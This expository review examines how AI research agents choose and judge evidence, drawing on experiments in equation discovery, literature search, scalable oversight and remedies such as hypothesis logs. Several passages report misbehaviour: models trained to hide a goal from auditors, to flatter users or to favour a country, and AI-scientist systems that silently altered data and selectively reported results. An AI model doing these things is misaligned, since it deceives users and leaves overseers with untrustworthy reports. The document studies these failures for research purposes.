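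The labels in the last column are approximate. Xiao and Yu assigned a loss to the earliest step with a clear fall of at least 20 points, and labeled the rest "after opening". Part of MiniMax M2.5's loss could therefore have come from opening fewer documents. Any threshold from 10 to 30 points gave the same labels.

Percentages based only on trials in which a model opened a document can also mislead. Those trials may have been easier or harder than the rest, so they can't be used to infer what would have happened if the model had opened a document every time.

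The losses at retrieval may have come from searching for the name the user suggested. When the user suggested an author, the share of queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 15% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The search tool matched keywords, and three documents supported the wrong author, so a single query with that name could fill a page of results. Xiao and Yu accept that they can't tell whether the models preferred agreement or just repeated the user's words. Searching for the name is also a natural way to check a suggestion, since it is a positive test. The harm came from seldom following it with a query that left the name out.

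They also accept that the effect may be sycophancy or ordinary trust in the user. In a further condition, each model stated its own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only clear change was an improvement in GLM-5. Because the people and works were invented, a model had no basis for a guess and little reason to stick to one, so this is weak evidence that models are swayed less by their own hypotheses than by a user's. A better test would let a model form a wrong hypothesis from misleading early evidence, with no user involved, and then record what it searches for next.

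## Why the choice of experiments matters for autonomous agents

Jhaveri and colleagues call the distinction between choosing and judging evidence critical for autonomous agents, but they don't argue for it. An argument would need four premises:

1. An autonomous agent creates the record it later reasons from.
2. However well the agent judges that record, it cannot recover a result it never sought.
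3. A reviewer who sees only the record cannot easily see what is missing from it.
4. Present agents choose their tests poorly.

If all four are true, an agent can reach a false conclusion while its record contains no evidence against it, so neither the agent nor the reviewer has a reason to recheck it. This can happen even to an agent with no bias, because evidence-selection bias is only one cause of poorly chosen experiments.

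### A record of the agent's own making

Suppose an agent suspects that the database is slowing down a website, and it times only pages that use the database. Its notes then describe only those pages, so whenever it consults them it finds more slow database pages. A human engineer working alone could do the same. Shops in a self-confirming equilibrium could too, because while they keep their prices high they don't see the evidence that a price cut would be safe. The main difference is that an autonomous agent can take more steps before anyone else adds to the record.

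*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent log each hypothesis, its starting probability, the tests, the evidence and every change of belief. In three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". The paper concludes that the verdicts depended on how the agent read the evidence rather than on its initial guesses. But the agent also chose the tests, so we can't tell from the log whether other tests would have led to other verdicts. The pattern doesn't prove bias either, because good guesses should mostly be supported. If ten independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being true, all ten will be true about 11% of the time.

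Most agents don't yet create the whole record. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) discusses several well-known AI contributions to science, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures. In each case, people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. The first premise is therefore true to a degree, and becomes truer as people hand more of these decisions to agents.

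### The hidden peak

Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, built an experiment in which a small part of the possible evidence decides everything. An agent had to discover an equation that relates an output y to three inputs. The true equation was

y = 10x₁/(5 + x₁) × [1/(1 + x₂/2) + peak] + noise

The output rises and levels off as x₁ grows, falls smoothly as x₂ grows, and doesn't depend on x₃. The peak is a narrow bump that covers 7% of the range of x₂. The bump can raise the output above the smooth curve by 31 times the standard deviation of the noise, but it is almost undetectable outside that 7%.

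Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol each attempted 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time. Both started with the same four measurements, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent proposed up to three equations and chose two combinations of inputs to measure. A program fitted the equations to the data and ranked them. Cang counted a trial as solved if the top-ranked equation predicted new points about as accurately as the noise allowed.

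| Method | Trials that entered the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |
| Random sampling | 82% expected | Proposes no equations |
| Always measuring the middle of the widest gap in x₂ | 32 of 32 | Proposes no equations |

The figure for random sampling follows from the 24 measurements, each with a 7% chance of landing in the region:

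1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁴ = 0.82

Both agents did worse than chance at entering the region. The gap-filling method did best, but it had the advantage of being given the input to search.

The way the program ranked equations helps to explain the agents' failure. It used the Bayesian information criterion, for which a lower score is better:

score = misfit + k × ln N

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of measurements. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its position, height and width. With 20 measurements, these parameters add about 9 to the score. If no measurement lies in the gap where the peak would be, the peak doesn't improve the fit, so smooth curves score better.

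These smooth curves made nearly the same predictions across the gap. They differed most near x₂ = 0, where they were steepest, and GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring there. It took 70% of its measurements at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2. For each chosen point, Cang divided the disagreement among the top three equations by the largest disagreement available anywhere. The median ratio was 0.92 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 0.48 for Sonnet 5.5. Before GPT-6.1-Sol entered the region, even the largest disagreement was typically only 0.68 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the differences it was measuring were too small to see clearly.

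GPT-6.1-Sol did worse, although it tested more consistently where its hypotheses disagreed. That is standard advice for choosing experiments, and it failed here because the agent's hypothesis space left out the true equation. Cang likens this to confirmation bias, but the failure did not come from a preference for confirmation. An agent choosing experiments to confirm its hypotheses would have had no reason to avoid the gap, because all its leading equations predicted almost the same value there and it would have predicted a confirming result.

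The comparison doesn't prove that following disagreement caused the failure, because the two agents differed in other ways, such as the number of equations they proposed per trial (about 39 for Sonnet 5.5 and 23 for GPT-6.1-Sol). Both agents also chose whole-number values of x₂ about four-fifths of the time. Sonnet 5.5 entered 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that fell between whole numbers. Neither agent could run code or use a calculator, whereas a working research agent could write a short program to spread out its measurements. The task was also designed to reward spreading out. If the curve had contained no peak, measurements in the middle of the gap would have looked wasteful.

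### What later judgement can and cannot recover

Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet 5.5, making 64 in all. The agent solved 11 of the 32 trials in which it entered the peak region and none of the 32 in which it didn't. Judging the existing data carefully could not have helped in the latter trials, because a smooth curve and a curve with a peak in the gap predict the same measurements outside the gap. The likelihood ratio between the two curves on those data is 1, or very close to it.

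Good judgement could still have led the agent to distrust its conclusion. An agent that notices a wide gap in its data can measure there if it has measurements left. In these trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved 9 of the 11 in which it saw a departure of at least ten standard deviations by round 9, and none of the eight in which the first such departure came in the last three rounds. The second premise is therefore safest in a limited form, which is that judgement cannot replace a missing result but can lead an agent to look for one while there is time.

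Entering the region was also not enough. Sonnet 5.5 solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions inside the peak, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. Cang infers that current agents revise their equations well once they have the right data. This may overrate the agents, because one that already suspects a peak is likely to take more measurements around it. The extra measurements could therefore be a result of good judgement as well as an aid to it. In 13 trials the departures were weaker, and in 11 of these the leading equation never acquired a peak.

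### When agents choose well

The fourth premise is too broad. When Kuroki and colleagues gave agents a list of candidate reaction mechanisms that included the true one, the best agent beat a design that spread its experiments out, even though the agent's experiments covered less of the available range. Focusing on the differences between known candidates worked there. In Cang's experiment, nobody had listed the true equation, and spreading the experiments out would have been the better way to find the peak.

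*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also tested the choice of experiments from a fixed list, using biological data. One method had a language model simulate the possible outcomes and then picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain. It reached a given level of belief with roughly 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice. Simply prompting Opus 5 to choose worked almost as well, so current models can pick experiments from a list much better than chance.

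Agents seem to do worse on open-ended problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents research questions that human researchers had already studied. In pilot runs the agents often settled on an approach too soon, so the organisers required them to explore for a minimum time first. They still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. The human researchers noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled the ideas they themselves had started with, which suggests that the problem was less the agents' initial ideas than what they did with them. *EurekaBench* (2026) also found that agents often relied on untested assumptions and stopped without exploring further, although they were good at making accurate predictions.

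These weaknesses may not last. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) noted that language models struggle to adapt their questions to what they have learned, but found that training can improve this skill. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that agents tend to choose experiments poorly when they have to come up with the hypotheses themselves.

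### What a reviewer can see

Gaps in an agent's measurements are easy to spot when the variable has a known range. A reviewer who plotted GPT-6.1-Sol's measurements would see most of them clustered at two values of x₂ and long stretches with none. Gaps are harder to spot when an agent searches the scientific literature or investigates why a business is losing customers, because nobody has a complete list of the places it could have looked.

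The reviewer may also see only part of the agent's record. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out AI research and write papers about it. Both sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those with strong results on the test data, even if their earlier results were weak.

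Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether such flaws were present. Given only the final paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Full records are therefore worth asking for, but they cover only what the agent did and omit any experiments it never thought of.

A reviewer who can look for evidence independently should do better than one who only reads the record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people who could do this in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can check the work of more capable AI systems. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

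The participants first said how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This can be a good reason. Suppose a woman is 75% sure of an answer, and her research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never contradict a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to

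0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.83

But across many wrong answers, her average confidence should fall. She would find nothing 60% of the time and end at 0.83, and find the mistake 40% of the time and end at 0, for an average of 0.50. The participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead. They may have overestimated how likely their research was to expose a mistake, searched one-sidedly, or misread what they found. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, because the participants both chose their sources and judged them.

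The group with research questions gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without them. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions attached to wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth, so the questions were not very good help.

The experiment provides limited evidence about oversight today. The participants were not experts in most of the subjects, the model dates from 2023, and GPT-4 answered only 12 of the questions incorrectly. No group did the research without first seeing an AI answer, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the answer influenced the search. The participants also reviewed single answers, while someone reviewing an agent's work may have to check a record of several hundred steps.

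### When the reviewer is an agent

AI developers increasingly use agents to audit other models, and these auditors face the same problem of choosing what to test. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers trained a goal into a model and taught the model to keep it secret. An agent then had to discover the goal. Working alone, it succeeded 13% of the time. Its developers reported that it struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses". Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

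The improvement doesn't show how much harm the fixation did, because repetition alone could produce a similar gain if somebody could recognise the right answer. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audit them. Some agents received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the model. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, for example that the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries hardly ever considered. Agents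 with the summaries found the hidden behaviour slightly less often, in 30.9% of runs compared with 35.5%.

The hypotheses in this case came from the summaries, so the agents' behaviour is closer to trusting a source too much than to defending their own idea. The agents also misjudged evidence. One model had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

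Adding a second agent as a reviewer may not reveal the experiments the first agent missed if both think of the same hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two fields of natural science, and the models tended to come up with similar ones.

### The objection from ignored evidence

The most serious objection to singling out the choice of experiments is that better experiments are of little use to an agent that ignores their results. The evidence for this objection comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, in which Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing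 hypotheses, such as identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution.

The researchers then analysed the reasoning in a sample of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and marked how the steps were connected. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time on 25 of the records. The most relevant findings were:

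| Pattern in the agent's record | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents therefore fail at judging evidence at least as visibly as at choosing it. In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run, including the results of its tests. One or two steps improved performance on some procedural tasks. On the tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

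An agent that uses its evidence badly can gain more from better judgement than from better experiments. Suppose it sees the decisive evidence half the time, answers correctly 40% of the time when it has seen it, and 10% of the time when it hasn't. It is right in

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%

of cases. Perfect experiments would raise this to 40%, while perfect judgement of the same evidence would raise it to 55%. The balance will vary between models, since Xiao and Yu found that some lost the decisive evidence while searching and others after reading it.

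The percentages in the table are less decisive than they look, however. The 68% is the share of records in which the agent left evidence unused at least once, not the share of all evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, on procedural tasks, where many results may have needed no response, and it was 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 53% of records with untested hypotheses show a failure to gather evidence, which supports the original argument. The models are also older than the ones in Cang's experiment.

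The comparison also favours the objection because ignored results are easier to count than useful experiments that an agent never ran. Ríos-García and colleagues could count ignored results from the records, but counting the missing experiments would require first working out what they would have been. Faults of judgement will therefore tend to look more common than faults of choice, whichever does more damage.

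The same difference makes misjudged evidence easier to correct. A result that the agent ignored is still in the record, but someone has to read the record and judge the result better. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) shows that an agent may ignore even the solution to its task. The researchers planted the solution where agents would come across it. On a set of software problems, in more than 96% of the cases where agents passed over the solution, their reasoning never mentioned it. A language model that examined the records found no case in which an agent had rejected the solution because it suspected a trap.

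### What an outside check can catch

Both kinds of failure do less harm when something other than the agent determines whether the answer is right. The clearest case is mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. Bisht and colleagues point out that it either verifies the result or returns a detailed error message within seconds. Even if an agent tries only its favourite approach and is far too confident in it, the program will reject a faulty proof. Poor choices then waste time or leave the problem unsolved, but they don't produce a false theorem.

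Suppose an AI system produces a long proof of an open conjecture, and a proof assistant accepts it. Mathematicians can be sure that each step follows without knowing which ideas the system tried and abandoned. They would still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a proof assistant only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

Outside checks of scientific hypotheses are usually slower and less complete. Bisht and colleagues give the example of new materials. Computing whether a material is stable can take hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. An agent could pursue a false hypothesis for a long time before such a check stopped it.

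Even a simple check can help if the agent doesn't choose what the check covers. Cang scored the final equations on 4,096 random combinations of inputs, and every smooth curve failed, with an error about four times what noise alone would produce. Fifty random points would usually have been enough to expose the problem, because they have a 97% chance of including at least one in the peak region. Fifty more measurements at x₂ = 0 would have included none.

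## Methods for reducing each bias

An outside check can reject a false conclusion, but it doesn't improve the agent's next investigation. Researchers have tried to improve how investigations are done through instructions, training, calculation and record-keeping. These methods act on different steps of an investigation, and one applied to the wrong step may do nothing or even cause harm. For example, better searching does little to help an agent that misreads what it finds.

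### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy for biased judging is to ask, at each step, whether you would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. It comes from *Considering the Opposite* (1984), in which Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment where students read conflicting studies of the death penalty. Telling some students to ask themselves this question largely removed the bias, while telling others to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference.

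People who are asked to be fair probably think they already are. Asking how they would judge the same method if it had produced the opposite result gives them something specific to do. This can lead them to overcorrect, though. A chemist who gets a surprising answer from her machine is right to trust the machine less afterwards, so insisting on identical quality ratings for welcome and unwelcome studies goes slightly too far. The weight given to each result should stay the same.

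In a second experiment, Lord and colleagues had people choose questions to find out about someone's personality. People chose less one-sided questions when the materials brought the opposite personality to mind, and this again worked better than asking them to be fair. Bringing the opposite to mind therefore helped with both judging evidence and choosing questions. But a balanced set of questions can still be uninformative. An interviewer who asks one leading question about parties and another about quiet evenings treats both hypotheses alike but may learn almost nothing.

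### Prompts that change the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods psychologists had developed for people playing Wason's number game. **Dual-Goal** replaces "yes" and "no" with the labels DAX and MED from Tweney's experiment, and the model has to guess a rule for each label on every turn.

The **Think-in-Opposites** prompt instructs the model to pick one feature of an example triple and propose a triple that is the opposite in that respect. Starting from 2-4-6, the model might pick the rising order and test 6-4-2. If 6-4-2 doesn't fit the rule, the order probably matters; otherwise, it probably doesn't. The prompt also advises testing both triples that confirm the current idea and ones that contradict it.

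These are the averages across models:

| Models | Instructions | Found the rule | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in thinking mode | Plain | 42% | 0.30 |
| Six in thinking mode | Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Six in thinking mode | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| Five without thinking | Plain | 19% | 0.44 |
| Five without thinking | Dual-Goal | 13% | 0.46 |
| Five without thinking | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |

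The paper's headline result, a rise in success from 42% to 56%, matches the results for thinking models alone, averaged over the two prompts. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites improved results slightly and Dual-Goal made them worse, and neither clearly changed the I:C ratio.

Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced confirmation bias, but their results allow other explanations. Dual-Goal raised the thinking models' I:C ratio by more than twice as much as Think-in-Opposites did, yet success rates were about the same. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. The ratio can stay nearly flat because an opposite triple isn't always a negative test. For example, 6-4-2 still fits the guess "all even".

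The experiment in which models saw a list of twelve possible rules had a similar result. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the I:C ratios of the two larger Qwen3 models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but one model's success rate stayed at 79% and the other's rose only from 77% to 79%. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Extra negative tests helped the larger models little once they could see the possible rules.

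Dual-Goal may have helped partly by bringing new rules to mind. With it, average success rose from 14% to 72% on rules about signs, such as "all negative", but fell from 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime. Sign rules made up 15 of the 80 episodes but accounted for about 70% of the net gain. A model that has to describe the triples that break a rule may be more likely to notice that signs could matter, although the experiment didn't test this.

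### Training the habit into a model

A prompt works only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried training. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites instructions. A student model then received the same game histories with the plain instructions and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and proposed triples. The training left out the turns on which the teacher guessed the rule, because the aim was to improve exploration rather than guessing.

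| Student | Teacher | Found the rule | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain instructions | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

The larger model did about as well after training as it had with the prompt. The smaller model improved from 21% to 35% after training on its own games, but this gain narrowly missed statistical significance. It did much better with the larger model as its teacher. This was true even when the larger model had only plain instructions and the smaller model's I:C ratio did not clearly rise, so part of the benefit came from copying a more capable model.

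The training and test games used different rules, but many were similar. For example, training included "all end with 6" and "ascending", while the test included "all end with 1" and "descending". Since the students also copied the teacher's reasoning, they may have learned which kinds of rule to consider as well as how to test them.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether training on the number game alone carried over to the blicket task, in which the model must work out which objects switch on a machine. After the training, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%, and its I:C ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. Qwen3-8B improved only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance. Qwen3-32B without this training scored higher, at 86%, when given Think-in-Opposites instructions written for the blicket task.

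They also gave both models competition mathematics problems. When a model's answer was wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the untrained version, and 40% of the Beyond AIME problems, compared with 30%. Both gains were statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, were not significant, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

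If training had taught one general habit, we might expect Qwen3-8B to improve on the blickets too. The final mathematics scores also count problems that a model solved on the first attempt, so they don't isolate self-correction. A model that has just been told its answer is wrong also has no mixed evidence to weigh. Being willing to try another approach is useful, but it doesn't show that training a model to choose tests makes it judge results more fairly.

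### Letting a calculation choose the test

A program can also take the choice of test away from the language model. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, did this with models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes a small pool of possible rules in ordinary language.
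2. GPT-3.5 turns each rule into code that predicts the result of any experiment.
3. A program gives each rule a weight, favouring short rules and rules that fit the results so far.
4. A language model suggests experiments that would support or refute each rule in the pool.
5. The program calculates the expected information gain of each suggestion and runs the best one.
6. The language model revises the rules that fit worst, and the program updates the weights.

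Suppose that the pool for 2-4-6 contains "rising by two" with a weight of 0.5, "all even" with 0.3 and "rising numbers" with 0.2, and that the answers are always right. The expected gain of a test is then the uncertainty about its answer:

| Test | Rules that predict "yes" | Chance of "yes" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | All three | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| 1-2-3 | Rising numbers | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
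| 1-3-5 | Rising by two, rising numbers | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| 4-10-20 | All even, rising numbers | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The program picks 4-10-20. If the answer is "yes", the program eliminates "rising by two", and the other two rules have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The language model can then generate a replacement, such as "rising even numbers".

This method addresses both biases. The program chooses among the suggested tests with no preference for results that agree with a hypothesis, and Bayes' rule fixes how much each result counts. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on a version of Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of blocks to discover a hidden rule. After seven experiments, it classified an average of 6.55 out of 8 new arrangements correctly. People had averaged 5.26, and a language model that played the game directly averaged 4.60. On 20 puzzles like the blicket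 task, the method solved 35% perfectly, while the language model playing directly solved none perfectly.

They also found that the language models proposed and revised rules well but did not consistently suggest better experiments than random guessing. Newer models choose much better than chance from a fixed list of experiments, so calculating which experiment to run may now add less. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better experiments and how much from better judging, because the direct player lacked both calculations.

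The quality of the pool still limits the method. In Cang's experiment, no smooth curve could represent the hidden peak. In Chari and Pattanaik's number game, very informative answers sometimes left the learner with too few usable rules.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on puzzles about which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The models reliably solved the puzzles when any one blicket was enough, but struggled when the machine needed several together. The researchers reduced this bias by drawing many hypotheses from the model and eliminating those that the results contradicted.

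Sampling helps because a model that rarely thinks of a hypothesis may still produce it eventually. Suppose it proposes a rule that needs several blickets together once in every ten attempts. Twenty independent attempts would include at least one such rule with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

If the tests contradict all the other hypotheses, this one remains, however unlikely the model initially thought it was. Samples from one model tend to resemble each other, so the real chance is probably lower. Strict elimination also needs reliable results. If one answer in ten is wrong, the true hypothesis has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, probability of remaining after ten tests, so weighing the hypotheses by Bayes' rule is safer.

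Sometimes the agent isn't considering the right kind of hypothesis at all. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) used a blicket machine whose rule could change partway through. One addition to the agent was a fixed plan for exploring, combining, reflecting and verifying. Another was a set of monitors that checked for signs of trouble, such as a previously reliable rule that had stopped working, and added a new step to the plan when they found one. The fixed plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors kept agents from committing too early to the outdated rule.

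Neither addition reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time. Three of the four monitors checked for a particular surprise that the designers had also built into the tests. Such monitors can lead an agent to consider more hypotheses, but mainly of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

### Keeping a record of hypotheses and evidence

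Written records are a more general remedy, since an agent can use them to see both what it has neglected to test and which results it has ignored. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a logging system from July 2026 called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent may change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less.

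The paper compared an agent using the protocol with one that made and revised ordinary plans. Both used GPT-5.5 and tried to explain which crystal structures a simulation program favored. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol regularly used evidence to update its beliefs and then reached a verdict.

This result describes how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were more accurate, and it comes from three runs of each agent. The study's design also partly guarantees the result, because the protocol provides a tool for recording changes of belief and the analysis counted uses of that tool. The planning agent had no such tool and may have changed its mind without saying so.

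The protocol doesn't guarantee fair judgement either. The agent decides how far each result should move its belief and certifies which computed results are trustworthy enough to count. An agent that examined unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones could therefore pass every check despite its evaluation bias. The record makes this bias easier to discover, because a reviewer can compare the agent's reasons for accepting some results and setting others aside.

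EpiCompass, a system from November 2026, has a clearer test of accuracy. As described in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it keeps a tree of hypotheses and marks each result as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each one. After every experiment, it updates the agent's beliefs and flags unexplained results. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, EpiCompass generates four and picks one for its fit with the evidence and its novelty. The agent must review the whole tree before submitting an answer.

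They compared it with three alternatives on the same budget of experiments. One was a plain agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. Hypothesis Search also generated four hypotheses at a time and chose one, but kept no tree. Popper ran experiments designed to refute the agent's answer before it submitted. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of tasks, discovering altered laws of physics and discovering what determines the speed of a reaction:

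| Task and model | Plain agent | Hypothesis Search | Popper | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Physics, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Physics, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Reactions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Reactions, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
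| Reactions, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass did best in every row, though by a small margin with Gemini 3.7 Flash on reactions. Popper's results were much less consistent. Attempts at refutation helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on both kinds of task but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on reactions by 17 points, so making an agent try to refute its own hypothesis isn't a dependable remedy by itself.

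Yu and colleagues also counted errors on the physics tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The designers meant the EpiCompass record to improve both judging and exploring, but it helped mostly with judging. With EpiCompass, the agent kept a belief despite recognising conflicting evidence in 9.5% of runs, down from 15.7%. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Failures of exploration, such as sticking to a narrow set of hypotheses, fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

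The researchers then removed parts of the system one after another. On the reaction tasks, removing the belief updates caused most of the loss, lowering accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9%. On the physics tasks, removing them lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, while the last step, removing the generation and selection of several hypotheses, lowered it by 6.8. The order of removal can affect such figures, but they suggest that which half of the remedy helps more depends on the task.

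### Matching the remedy to the fault

Xiao and Yu also tested two added instructions on six of their models, in the trials where a user suggested a wrong answer. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to read at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen.

The table shows percentage-point changes relative to trials with the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction. "Opening" means opening at least one document that opposed the suggestion.

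| Model | Where the loss had appeared | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Seek opposing evidence: opening | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Retrieval | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieval | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | Opening | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | After opening | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
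| MiniMax M2.5 | After opening | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No loss detected | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The instruction to seek opposing evidence worked as intended for the first three models, which had missed that evidence while searching or choosing what to open. Their accuracy rose by about as much as the rate at which they opened opposing documents. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered nearly all of the 42 points it had lost because of the suggestion. The instruction to read both sides helped these models less, perhaps because it covers only answers the model has already seen. A model that has found only the suggested name can follow that instruction without searching further.

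GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, although it opened opposing documents only 1.5 points more often. Those extra documents could explain at most 1.5 points of the gain, so nearly all of the improvement from this search instruction came from how the model judged the evidence it had. Part of the gain may also have come from a greater willingness to answer, since GLM-5 had declined to choose in 22% of the trials with a wrong suggestion.

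With the instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The additional openings could account for at most 7 of those points, even if every one had turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the figures are taken at face value, the instruction also made the model's judgement worse. Searching for evidence against its leading answer may have led it to doubt that answer even when it was right.

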